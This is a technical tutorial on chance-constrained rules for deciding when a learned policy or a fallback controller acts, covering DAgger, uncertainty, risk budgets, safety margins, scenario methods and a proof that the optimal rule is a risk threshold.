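# Chance-constrained decision rules for letting a learned policy act

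## Sharing control between a learned policy and a fallback

When a self-driving car has a person ready at the wheel, either a learned policy or the person can control it. A learned policy is a function trained to turn observations, such as camera images and laser range measurements, into actions, such as a steering angle or a planned path. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of this kind. Its policy is a neural network of about 140 million parameters, trained on a large body of expert human driving. It runs on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, plans the next six seconds of motion and revises the plan ten times a second. Drivers or safety testers supervise it and must step in when necessary.

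*Learner* is the general word for the trained policy, which papers on imitation learning usually call the novice. The *fallback* acts when the learner may not, and can be a human expert or an older, more cautious controller. A *decision rule* is the test that chooses which of the two acts at each step, and the *learner's share* is the fraction of actions the rule gives to the learner. A chance-constrained decision rule maximizes that share while keeping the probability of failure below a stated limit.

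In the Chinese cars, the decision rule is the driver's judgement. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was reasonable, or start correcting only after the car has misbehaved. Ren and colleagues retrained the policy on 11,162 recorded takeovers and tested it in scenes reconstructed from real driving. Copying the drivers' corrections as recorded raised the success rate from 70.87% to 75.30%. A method that could also shift corrections earlier, or substitute one of the policy's own plans, reached 81.60%. Late and needless takeovers probably explain part of the difference between the two methods, although the second method differed in other ways too.

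The learner's share of control was already being used to measure progress in 2016. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to steer from camera images. They reported that it steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulation, they counted each intervention as six seconds without the network in control, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90%. A needless takeover lowered the score as much as one that prevented a crash. A dangerous policy can therefore have a high share of control, so any useful rule has to account for the probability of failure separately.

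### Why a copied policy drifts

Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a function that reproduces the expert's action from what the expert observed. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has wandered towards the verge. If a small steering error takes the car there, the learned policy has few examples of how to recover. Bojarski and colleagues found that a network trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road. They added artificially shifted and rotated camera views to the training data, each labelled with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

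Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that drift can raise the expected number of mistakes in a run to the order of T²e, where T is the number of steps and e is the learner's probability of a mistake at each step, measured on states that the expert visits. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most about Te. After that mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar states and may go wrong at every remaining step, which adds at most T mistakes.

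A minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a policy would average 0.06 mistakes per minute if mistakes had no effect on later states. The worst-case bound, which grows with the square of the number of steps, is 36. Ross and colleagues note that mistakes do grow this fast in some problems, though they grow more slowly in many real tasks.

The guarantees are even weaker for steering and other continuous actions. The quadratic bound counts exact matches with the expert's action, which makes sense for a choice among a few buttons but hardly for an angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems on which any smooth, deterministic learner has an error in operation that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data,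 even though the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space avoid this growth in error, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it on the constructed problems. Cloning can still be useful, but a low error on recorded driving gives, at best, a very weak bound on the probability of failure once the policy is driving.

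### The DAgger loop

The usual remedy is to collect the expert's actions in the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues gave the procedure its standard form under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first drives alone to produce an initial dataset, on which the learner trains. Each later round has four steps:

1. Run the mixture. Expert and learner share control for a number of steps, and a decision rule picks whose action the system executes at each one.
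2. Record the expert's action in every state visited, including the states in which the learner acted.
3. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the learner on the whole collection.

After the last round, the designer keeps whichever version of the policy performs best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues tried the loop on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Under behavioural cloning, extra laps of expert driving did not improve the policy, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

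Their guarantee replaces T²e with uTe, where e is now the error on states gathered during the loop and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the improvement is large. But u can be as large as T when a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning. The bound covers only the expected cost of the trained policy, not failures during the training rounds.

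That omission mattered little in a game that puts a fallen kart back on the track, but it matters more on a road. The system tends to follow a safe path through states much like those already in the data when the expert acts, but it is likely to reach new states when the learner acts. The expert's recorded action is more useful for training in those new states, but the system may also be closer to a crash.

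Variants of the loop are still in regular use. *OPTED* (2026) uses it to fine-tune driving policies, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) runs it across several robots at once, with human operators taking over when a correction is needed. The robot study trains only on stretches in which a human supplied every action, to exclude the hesitation and abrupt movements around a change of control.

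### A coin toss that ignores danger

Under DAgger's original decision rule, the expert acts at each step of round i with probability β_i, and the learner acts otherwise. The designer starts with a high β and lowers it over the rounds, because the first versions of the policy make many mistakes and would fill the dataset with states that a better policy never visits. The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds tend to zero.

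Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) tested the rule in *DropoutDAgger* with a typical schedule. They started β, the expert's probability of acting, at 1 and multiplied it by 0.63 after each round. It falls to about 25% after three rounds, 10% after five and 1% after ten (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098). This probability doesn't depend on the system's state, so the expert is as likely to act when a robot is in open space as when it is about to hit a wall. After ten rounds, the expert acts on average about once in a 100-step episode, at a random step, however bad the learner's proposed actions are.

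Even when β is high, the expert rarely keeps control for long. At β = 0.63, the chance that the expert holds the next ten steps in a row is only about 1%, and a recovery manoeuvre may well need that many. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a human driver whose commands take effect only some of the time perceives something like a steering lag and adapts to it, which spoils the recorded actions as examples of good driving. They add that switching between two controllers can make the combined system unstable even if each is stable alone. In their simulated driving tests, DAgger's learning became erratic in later rounds, as β fell. They suspected the perceived lag but did not isolate it as the cause.

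Kelly and colleagues therefore let the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) calls this arrangement human-gated and contrasts it with robot-gated methods, in which the robot requests help based on its uncertainty or signs of failure. Human gating gives the expert unbroken control during a recovery, but someone must watch constantly and react fast enough. Robot gating removes the need for constant watching but relies entirely on the decision rule to determine when the robot needs help.

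Ross and colleagues designed the coin toss for learning, not as a safety device. They observed that the simplest version, in which the expert takes every action in the first round and none afterwards, often works best in practice.

### The two extremes, and the aim between them

Fixing β at 1 in every round gives behavioural cloning, since the expert always acts and the learner trains only on situations that the expert's driving reaches. If β is 0 instead, the learner always acts and the expert only supplies the actions to record.

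*DropoutDAgger* tested two extremes, the expert always in control and the learner always in control, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for distance covered. With the expert always in control, the combined system was as safe as the expert by construction, but the learner improved poorly. With the learner always in control, it improved about as fast as with other versions of DAgger, but the combined system performed worse. Noise in the learner's observations made both problems worse. The experiments counted the combined system as safe if it earned about as much reward as the expert alone. That is a reasonable proxy for a running robot, but average reward can stay high despite a rare disaster, and the experiments did not estimate a probability of failure.

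*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) aims to maximise the learner's share of actions while constraining the probability of failure. Its rule lets the learner act only when its action is within a set distance of the expert's and the disagreement about that action among a group of separately trained networks is below a set limit. The paper gives no method for choosing these two limits, so it doesn't quantify the probability of failure.

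### Two kinds of uncertainty

An ideal decision rule would use the probability that each proposed action leads to an unsafe state. Computing that probability directly requires a model of how the system behaves. Without one, many methods use the learner's uncertainty about its own action instead. Researchers conventionally divide that uncertainty into two kinds.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. A driving policy trained without snow has high epistemic uncertainty on a snowy road, because many functions fit its training data equally well but output different actions there. More demonstrations in snow would reduce it.

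*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as from a noisy sensor or an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional variable can.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one models the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a tossed coin, which is random for most purposes but largely predictable to someone who knows its exact physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual division contains contradictions.

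The distinction still matters in practice for a decision rule. When the learner hands over control in an unfamiliar state, it gets a demonstration that reduces the need to hand over there again. In a familiar but noisy state, the learner may stay uncertain however many demonstrations it receives, so a rule based on total uncertainty could keep calling the fallback indefinitely. That can be right if the fallback has information the learner lacks, as in one of the *DropoutDAgger* tests, where the expert had a simulated car's exact position and the learner had only noisy range measurements.

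### The same decision outside robotics

Operators of large language models face a similar choice when they try to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model receives each query first and either answers it or passes it to a more expensive model. The cheap model is the learner, the expensive one is the fallback, and the learner's share is the fraction of queries the cheap model answers. According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), production cascades generally decide by comparing a confidence signal with a threshold, but these signals have a well-documented calibration problem, in that the stated confidence does not match how often the answers are correct.

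If the queries are independent, a wrong answer to one does not affect the next, so there is no drift and it is natural to count failures per query. When a car drives itself, by contrast, mistakes accumulate within a trip, and a small probability of failure per step can add up to a large one over the whole trip.

In a cascade, the fallback can also be wrong, a possibility that robotics papers tend to assume away. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades on five benchmarks and found that two models together beat the best choice of a single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. In simulations where the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right, adding more models raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The gain did not persist when the score also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, since passing along a query that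 is hard for every model helps little. A learner's uncertainty therefore justifies handing over control only where the fallback is likely to do better.

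## Writing the goal as a chance constraint

A chance constraint puts an upper limit on the probability of an unwanted outcome. In control, the general problem is to choose a policy that is cheap on average and rarely breaks a stated requirement:

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(constraint violated) ≤ ε

P means probability, and the cost can be fuel, time or distance from a target. The number ε is the risk budget, so ε = 0.01 permits violations with a probability of at most 1%.

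Chance constraints come from operations research. Charnes and Cooper proposed them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty. They optimised decision rules instead of fixed plans, because a planner who will learn more before the next decision can do better with a rule for responding to that information than with a decision fixed now. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they gave conditions under which a planner can replace the problem with a deterministic one.

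Current controllers use much the same form. *Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new state. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026), the controller minimises expected cost over the planned steps. At each step, the control input must lie in a safe set with probability at least 1 − α, and α can vary between steps.

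### The learner's share as the objective

When a learned policy shares control with a fallback, both policies already exist and the designer chooses only the decision rule. Let d_t be 1 if the rule gives step t to the learner and 0 if it gives the step to the fallback. For an episode of T steps, the problem becomes:

maximise the expected value of (d_1 + … + d_T) / T, subject to P(failure during the episode) ≤ ε

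This is the general form with the fallback's share of the actions as the cost.

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formulates the same problem for separate cases, such as chest X-rays to diagnose or queries to a language model. It starts with an existing policy that people are reluctant to change, and looks for a new policy that agrees with it as often as possible while keeping the probability of a violation at or below ε. The existing policy corresponds to the learner. Agreement differs slightly from the learner's share, because a case where both policies would choose the same action counts as agreement whichever of them acts.

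The decision rule matters only for failure budgets between the lowest achievable failure rate and the learner's own. Suppose the learner alone fails in 4% of cases, and always picking the least risky action fails in 0.5%. No rule can then meet a budget below 0.5%, and with a budget of 4% or more the learner can act every time.

### What the risk budget counts

The same ε can describe very different levels of safety, depending on what counts as a failure. Joshi and colleagues define failure by setting a cutoff on a loss, which measures how bad a consequence is. If the loss is how far a car crosses the edge of its lane, a cutoff of 10 cm would include many harmless wobbles, while a cutoff of one metre would exclude some dangerous ones.

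Collisions are rare and damaging, so designers often measure something easier instead, such as human takeovers or large discrepancies between the learner's action and the expert's. Limiting large discrepancies to 1% does not guarantee that collisions stay within the same limit. Menda and colleagues note that a system can safely depart less from the expert's action as it gets closer to an unsafe state, so the same discrepancy may be harmless in open space but cause a crash beside a wall.

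The budget also needs a unit, such as a step or an episode. If failures are independent and each step has a 0.1% failure probability, the chance of at least one failure in a minute of driving, or 600 steps, is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. A budget per episode limits the risk over the whole episode, but the risk still builds up over many episodes. A system that fails in 5% of them has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20. In his lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that a constraint on one stage of a plan does not automatically give a guarantee over all stages or over indefinitely repeated operation.

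When queries are independent, a risk budget per case is enough. A car's budget is usually per trip, and trips vary in length, so a designer who allows a 1% risk per trip accepts a much higher risk per minute on a short trip than on a long one. The designer may prefer to fix the episode length or state the budget per hour.

A system with several requirements can have a separate constraint for each or one joint constraint for all of them. For example, a car may have to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with a 1% limit on the probability of breaking each requirement. The probability of breaking at least one can reach 2% if the two failures never happen together, and is at most 1% if one failure always accompanies the other. A joint constraint limits this combined probability directly. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) studied the joint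 form and showed that it becomes a deterministic nonlinear problem under certain restrictions. The same choice arises over time, where a limit can apply to each step separately or to the whole episode jointly.

### Other ways to limit harm

A designer could limit the average harm instead. For example, a policy that scrapes a kerb on every drive, with a harm of 1, has the same average harm as a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred, with a harm of 100. If failure means a harm above 50, the first policy never fails and the second fails on 1% of drives.

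*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) makes this objection to the usual formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which limits expected cumulative cost. That formulation is popular partly because it is easy to compute. It reduces to a linear program when the designer knows how the system behaves and the sets of states and actions are finite.

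A limit on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on failure probability when a crash has a cost of 1, ends the episode and is the only source of cost, because the expected cost then equals the probability of a crash. The two limits differ when harm accumulates and failure means that the total cost exceeds a threshold B. An expected-cost limit can still enforce a chance constraint in that case, because Markov's inequality gives P(C > B) ≤ E[C]/B for any nonnegative cost C. Keeping the expected cost at or below εB therefore keeps the failure probability at or below ε, but it also excludes many policies that meet the chance constraint.

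A chance constraint counts a violation by a centimetre the same as a violation by a metre. *Conditional value at risk* also accounts for severity. Let Z be the amount by which a robot intrudes on a required distance, with negative values meaning room to spare. For a 5% budget, the conditional value at risk is the average of Z over the worst 5% of outcomes, and the designer requires that average to be zero or less.

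Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. Z is 1 m in four of them, and the robot has half a metre to spare in the other 96. The violation probability is 4%, so the plan meets a 5% chance constraint. The worst five outcomes average (4 × 1 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.7 m, so the plan fails the stricter test. If the four intrusions were only 0.1 m each, the average would be −0.02 m and the plan would pass.

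Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) show in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that a limit on conditional value at risk always implies the chance constraint. They credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the idea of using this limit as a substitute. The set of plans that satisfy a chance constraint can have holes and separate pieces, which makes the best plan hard to find. Limiting conditional value at risk instead keeps the problem convex if the underlying constraint is convex, so a solver can find the best plan efficiently as long as it can compute the average in that limit.

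The strictest option is a worst-case bound, which must hold for every disturbance in an assumed set. Lee describes a common version in which the controller surrounds its planned path with a tube wide enough for all allowed errors. The bound rules out failure only while the real disturbances stay within the assumed set. Nemirovski and Shapiro present chance constraints as a compromise with this requirement, which can be impractical or impossible to meet. For example, a learned policy may output almost anything in an unfamiliar state, so a worst-case rule would nearly always leave control with the fallback.

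### From an episode budget to a step budget

A decision rule acts one step at a time, so a designer with a budget for the whole episode needs to convert it into a limit for each step. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Adding further events one at a time gives the *union bound*: the probability of at least one failure in T steps is at most p_1 + … + p_T, where p_t is the probability of failure at step t. The failures need not be independent.

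Splitting a 5% failure budget equally across an episode of 100 steps allows a 0.05% chance of failure per step. If failures were independent, the exact limit would be 0.0513%, so the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary. It is much stricter than necessary when failures occur together. Suppose the only possible fault is a broken sensor, which has a 0.05% chance of causing a failure at all 100 steps. Each step then has the maximum allowed chance of failure, but the episode's chance of failure is also only 0.05%, a hundredth of the budget.

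The per-step limit is looser if the learner acts only part of the time. If the rule lets it act in at most 40 of the 100 steps and the fallback adds no risk, each learner step may carry a risk of 5% / 40 = 0.125%. If the fallback adds a risk of 1% per episode, the remaining 4% allows 0.1% per learner step.

This calculation depends on how the designer measures risk. The risk of a learner step must include a crash that happens several steps later, after the fallback has taken over in a state it cannot recover from. The limit must also hold in the states where the learner acts, given the episode so far. A learner that fails in 0.125% of all recorded states may fail more often in the 40 states that the rule selects.

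### Spending the budget unevenly

An equal split leaves part of the risk budget unused when some steps are safer than others. Suppose the learner's risk is 0.01% at each of 90 steps on an open road and 0.3% at each of ten steps through a narrow gap. With a limit of 0.05% per step, the learner drives only on the open road. It takes 90% of the actions with a total risk of 0.9%, which is 4.1 percentage points below the 5% budget. *Risk allocation* lets the designer give each step a different limit. The ten steps through the gap add 3%, for a total of 3.9%, so the learner can drive all 100 steps within the budget. If each step through the gap had a risk of 0.6% instead, the learner could take six of them.

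An iterative method can start with equal limits and move unused risk to the steps that need it. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) cites one such method, iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams published in 2008 for model predictive control with a joint chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (2023) divides the budget between two sources of risk, uncertainty about the surroundings and errors in following the planned path, in the same optimisation that plans the robot's movement.

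These methods allocate risk to a plan before the robot carries it out. A decision rule for a learned policy usually has to allocate risk as it goes, without knowing whether a narrow gap lies ahead. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for separate cases, the best rule is to use the fallback when it would remove more than a threshold amount of risk.

### The Gaussian margin

Once a step has a risk limit, the designer must turn it into a test that the system can run. Suppose that a planner predicts a clearance of m metres between a robot and an obstacle, and that the true clearance has a Gaussian, or normal, distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. A collision occurs if the true clearance is below zero, which has probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This probability is at most ε exactly when

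m ≥ zσ, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

The random problem is now a deterministic one that requires a predicted clearance of at least z standard deviations. For a risk of 1%, z is 2.33, so a standard deviation of 0.1 m requires 0.23 m of clearance and one of 0.3 m requires 0.70 m.

| Risk allowed | z | Clearance for σ = 0.1 m | Clearance for σ = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.16 m | 0.49 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 m | 0.70 m |
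| 0.125% | 3.02 | 0.30 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 0.33 m | 0.99 m |

Dividing a 5% budget among 100 steps makes the limit a hundred times stricter but only doubles the clearance that each step requires.

The margin depends on the state because the uncertainty does. A margin of 0.23 m everywhere would give a risk of 1% where σ is 0.1 m but about 22% where σ is 0.3 m. Using 0.70 m everywhere would keep the risk within 1%, but would stop the robot from passing through gaps it can measure well enough to pass safely.

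The uncertainty can also depend on direction. A camera may locate an obstacle to within 0.1 m across its line of sight but only to within 0.3 m along it. For a 1% risk, the robot then needs 0.23 m of clearance when it passes beside the obstacle and 0.70 m when it drives straight towards it. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) makes this calculation for robot arms. It combines the estimated uncertainty in an obstacle's position along the direction of possible contact with the error of the neural network that predicts the space the arm will sweep through, so the margin varies from place to place.

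*Intrinsic Stochastic Successive Convexification on SE(3) for Chance Constrained 6-DOF Rendezvous* (2026) applies the same margin to an approaching spacecraft, using the inverse normal distribution to tighten the constraints on its path. Both methods approximate a curved constraint with a straight one near the current plan, so the stated risk is accurate only if the approximation is good over the likely range of errors.

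The resulting decision rule lets a learned policy act if the predicted clearance after its action is at least zσ. The set of permitted actions shrinks near obstacles, and shrinks further where the system is unsure of its position or the action's effect.

### When the errors are not Gaussian

The Gaussian formula can badly understate the risk of rare, large errors. For example, a range finder might be exact in 98% of readings and place the obstacle one metre too far away in the other 2%. The error then has a mean of 0.02 m and a standard deviation of 0.14 m. The Gaussian margin for a risk of 1%, including the mean error, is about 0.35 m. A robot that plans for exactly that clearance collides whenever the bad reading occurs, so its actual risk is 2%. Lowering the allowed risk to 0.1% increases the margin only to about 0.45 m, so the actual risk stays at 2%, twenty times the limit.

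*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* notes that Gaussian assumptions can also make a controller too cautious. Its method estimates the prediction error without assuming a particular distribution.

A designer who knows only the mean and standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality, a bound that holds for every distribution with those two values. It replaces z with √((1 − ε)/ε). For a risk of 1% this is 9.95, so a standard deviation of 0.1 m requires about one metre of clearance instead of 0.23 m, a margin few systems could maintain at every step.

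Other methods assume a little more and get a smaller margin. One requires the violation probability to stay at or below ε for every distribution in a chosen family. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Robots* (2023) uses a family of distributions close to an estimated one, with closeness measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The method reduced the number of infeasible motions in simulations and robot experiments. The designer still has to choose the family's size.

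Nemirovski and Shapiro describe another bound, for independent errors with mean zero and a known maximum size. If error j can shift the clearance by at most r_j in either direction, a margin of Ω√(r_1² + r_2² + …) keeps the probability of a violation at or below exp(−Ω²/2). A risk of 1% requires Ω = 3.03. This margin is similar to the Gaussian one, but it uses each error's maximum size instead of its standard deviation.

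The *scenario approach* replaces the distribution with samples. The designer draws N independent examples of the uncertain quantities and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint in all N. To choose a clearance margin, for example, the designer could record N prediction errors and use the largest. The chance that more than a fraction ε of future errors exceeds this margin is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1%, 459 samples bring that chance below 1%.

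Like every scenario guarantee, this statement includes two probabilities. The 1% risk budget applies to future errors, and the other 1% is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the margin is too small.

Problems with more choices need more samples. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a general result for convex problems with n decision variables. With natural logarithms, and with δ as the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample, it is enough to take

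N ≥ (2n/ε) log(12/ε) + (2/ε) log(2/δ) + 2n

For 200 variables, with ε and δ both at 1%, this gives 285,063 samples. The number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, which is a serious problem for per-step budgets. Even the simple rule of taking the largest error needs 9,209 samples at 0.05% per step. The samples must also come from the conditions the system will operate in, so recordings of an expert's driving are not enough.

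### When harm accumulates

The margins so far test one moment at a time. Some failures depend on the whole history of a run, such as a total time spent outside the lane or the accumulated strain on a machine. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model for decisions in sequence, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. In a chance-constrained MDP, each action also has a safety cost, and the policy must keep the total within a cost budget B with high probability:

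P(c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … > B) ≤ ε

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The cost budget B is an amount of harm, and the risk budget ε is the probability that a complete run exceeds that amount.

The current state alone no longer determines the risk. Suppose that a run has two steps left, and that each has an independent 10% chance of incurring one unit of cost. If one unit of the cost budget remains, the run fails only if both steps incur a cost, which has a probability of 1%. If none remains, the run fails if either step incurs a cost, which has a probability of 19%. Two cars in the same place with the same number of steps left can therefore face very different risks because they incurred different costs earlier.

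Lu and Yi solve this problem by adding the remaining cost budget to the state, along with the time. They prove that state s, remaining budget b and time t together contain everything from the past that affects the probability of failure, once they have rounded the budget to a grid and cut the run off at a fixed horizon. A *Bellman recursion*, which computes a value for the present from the values of the situations that can follow, then gives the failure probability q:

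q(s, b, t) = the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − charge, t + 1)

The charge is the cost of action a, discounted for time. At the horizon, q is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi round the budget down and the charges up, and set aside an allowance for costs after the horizon. Any policy that meets the rounded constraint therefore also meets the original one.

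In practice, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are unknown. Lu and Yi estimate them by sampling each combination of state and action, then form the set of all probabilities that fit the samples reasonably well. At every step of the recursion, they use the probabilities in this set that make failure most likely. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. With high probability, the bound holds for all the candidate policies at once, so the designer can use the same data to choose the best policy without invalidating the guarantee.

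Their algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose upper bound is below ε by a chosen margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved", even though a safe policy may exist. With few samples, many transition probabilities fit the data, so the upper bound may be far above the true risk. Rounding can cause the same result even when the probabilities are known, if a policy's total cost is often just under the budget.

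Lu and Yi also give a version that learns directly from sampled runs, without estimating transition probabilities. It improves a policy by trial, then tests the final candidate on fresh runs. With an ε of 5% and a safety margin of 2 percentage points, it accepts the candidate only if the observed failure rate is at most 4%. For one constraint and 95% confidence, the test needs 18,445 runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.5% meets the 5% limit, but the test will almost certainly leave it unresolved. If there is a fallback, it is sensible to leave it in control while collecting more data.

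Lu and Yi tested the method that estimates transition probabilities in a simulated power network with a battery. The controller could charge the battery, discharge it or do nothing, and the chance of accumulated line overload exceeding its limit could be at most 15%. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best safe policy of its type in all 60. A comparison method, which enforced the same risk limit through expected cost and Markov's inequality, returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with perfect knowledge of the system, its reward would have been about 0.2% below the best safe policy's. In this example, the direct chance constraint greatly reduced the data required but increased the reward only slightly.

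The method also depends on conditions that a camera-driven policy does not meet. It requires a finite list of states and actions, a known limit on how many states can follow each action, and a solver for the final search. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

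## Why the best rule is a threshold on risk

The best rule is much easier to find when an action in one case has no effect on the next. For this version of the problem, Joshi and colleagues prove that the best rule is a threshold on how much risk the fallback would remove.

They preserve an established policy, whereas a learned policy is usually less trusted than its fallback. The same proof applies in both cases because it relies only on the aim of keeping one policy's actions as often as possible.

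### The theorem

Let x stand for everything the rule can observe about a case. The learner's action fails with probability l(x) and the fallback's with probability f(x). The score of the case is the difference in risk:

Δ(x) = l(x) − f(x)

If the fallback handled every case, the failure probability would be the average of f(x), written F. That leaves B = ε − F to spend on the learner. If S is the permitted set, meaning the cases in which the learner acts, the constraint is

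P(failure) = F + E[Δ(x) · 1{x in S}] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over all cases, and 1{x in S} is 1 when the learner acts and 0 when the fallback does.

Joshi and colleagues define the fallback as the least risky of a finite list of actions, so Δ is never negative. Suppose that the fallback alone meets the budget and the learner alone does not. They prove that some threshold τ then makes the following rule the best one:

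- The learner acts if Δ(x) is below τ.
- The fallback acts if Δ(x) is above τ.
- Where Δ(x) equals τ, the learner acts in just enough cases to bring the failure probability up to ε.

### Proof by exchange

Let S be the set of cases the threshold rule permits, and let S′ be any other set that meets the budget. Let A be the cases only in S, and A′ the cases only in S′. Moving from S to S′ removes A and adds A′.

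Every case in A has a score of at most τ, and every case in A′ has a score of at least τ. The threshold rule spends the whole of B and the other rule spends no more than B, so the cases in A′ cannot add more risk than the cases in A. Together these facts give

τ · P(A′) ≤ E[Δ · 1{A′}] ≤ E[Δ · 1{A}] ≤ τ · P(A)

Dividing by τ shows that A′ is no more frequent than A, so the exchange cannot increase the learner's share. If B is zero, τ is zero too, and the learner acts only where it is as safe as the fallback.

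Joshi and colleagues reach the same result by penalizing risk. They value a learner action at 1 − Δ/τ, which is positive exactly when Δ is below the threshold τ. The penalty per unit of risk, 1/τ, is also the rate at which the learner's share grows for small increases in the risk budget ε.

The argument is much older than learned policies. It appears in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the statistical test most likely to detect a real effect at a fixed probability of false alarm. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) recounts how later work extended the lemma to other yes-or-no decisions under a constraint.

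### Four kinds of item

Suppose a robot arm picks items out of a bin, one at a time. Either a learned policy or a human operator using remote control can make each pick. A failure is a dropped item. The operator never drops anything, and the failure budget is ε = 0.4% per item.

| Item | Frequency | Learner's risk | Risk added if the learner takes them all | What the best rule gives the learner |
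|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | All |
| Bags | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | All |
| Bottles | 15% | 2% | 0.30% | Two thirds |
| Tangled cables | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | None |

The learner would drop 1% of items if it made every pick. The best rule first gives it the boxes, which allow the most picks per unit of risk, and then the bags. Together these use half of the 0.40% risk budget. The other half covers two thirds of the bottles. Those bottles are 10% of all items and bring the learner's share of picks to 90%.

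A decision rule that tosses a coin regardless of the item, as DAgger's does, can give the learner only 40% of the picks, because 40% of 1% uses up the budget. Half of that budget goes to cables, which are one item in twenty.

The threshold here is 2%, five times ε. A designer who set the threshold at ε itself would let the learner pick only the boxes. The learner's share would fall to 50%, and the arm would drop 0.05% of items, an eighth of what the constraint allows. The constraint applies to the average over all items, so low risk on boxes offsets higher risk on bottles. Half of the drops under the best rule are bottles, although bottles are only a ninth of the learner's picks. Someone who ships only bottles would see a failure rate far higher than 0.4%.

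It doesn't matter which two thirds of the bottles the learner picks, since all bottles have the same risk. Joshi and colleagues assume that every individual observation x has probability zero, which lets a rule divide tied cases in any proportion, for example by where in the bin each bottle lies. If all bottles gave the same observation, the rule would have to choose the learner at random with probability two thirds. Without random choice, the learner's share would stop at 80%.

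When a rule must accept all cases of the same kind or none, the best rule may not even be a threshold. Suppose only two kinds of case need a decision. One makes up 10% of cases and has a risk of 1%, the other makes up 60% and has a risk of 1.5%, and the budget is 0.9%. Accepting the first adds 0.1% to the total risk and accepting the second adds 0.9%, so the budget does not cover both. A threshold rule without randomization can accept only the safer kind, which is 10% of cases. Accepting only the riskier kind stays within the budget and covers 60%.

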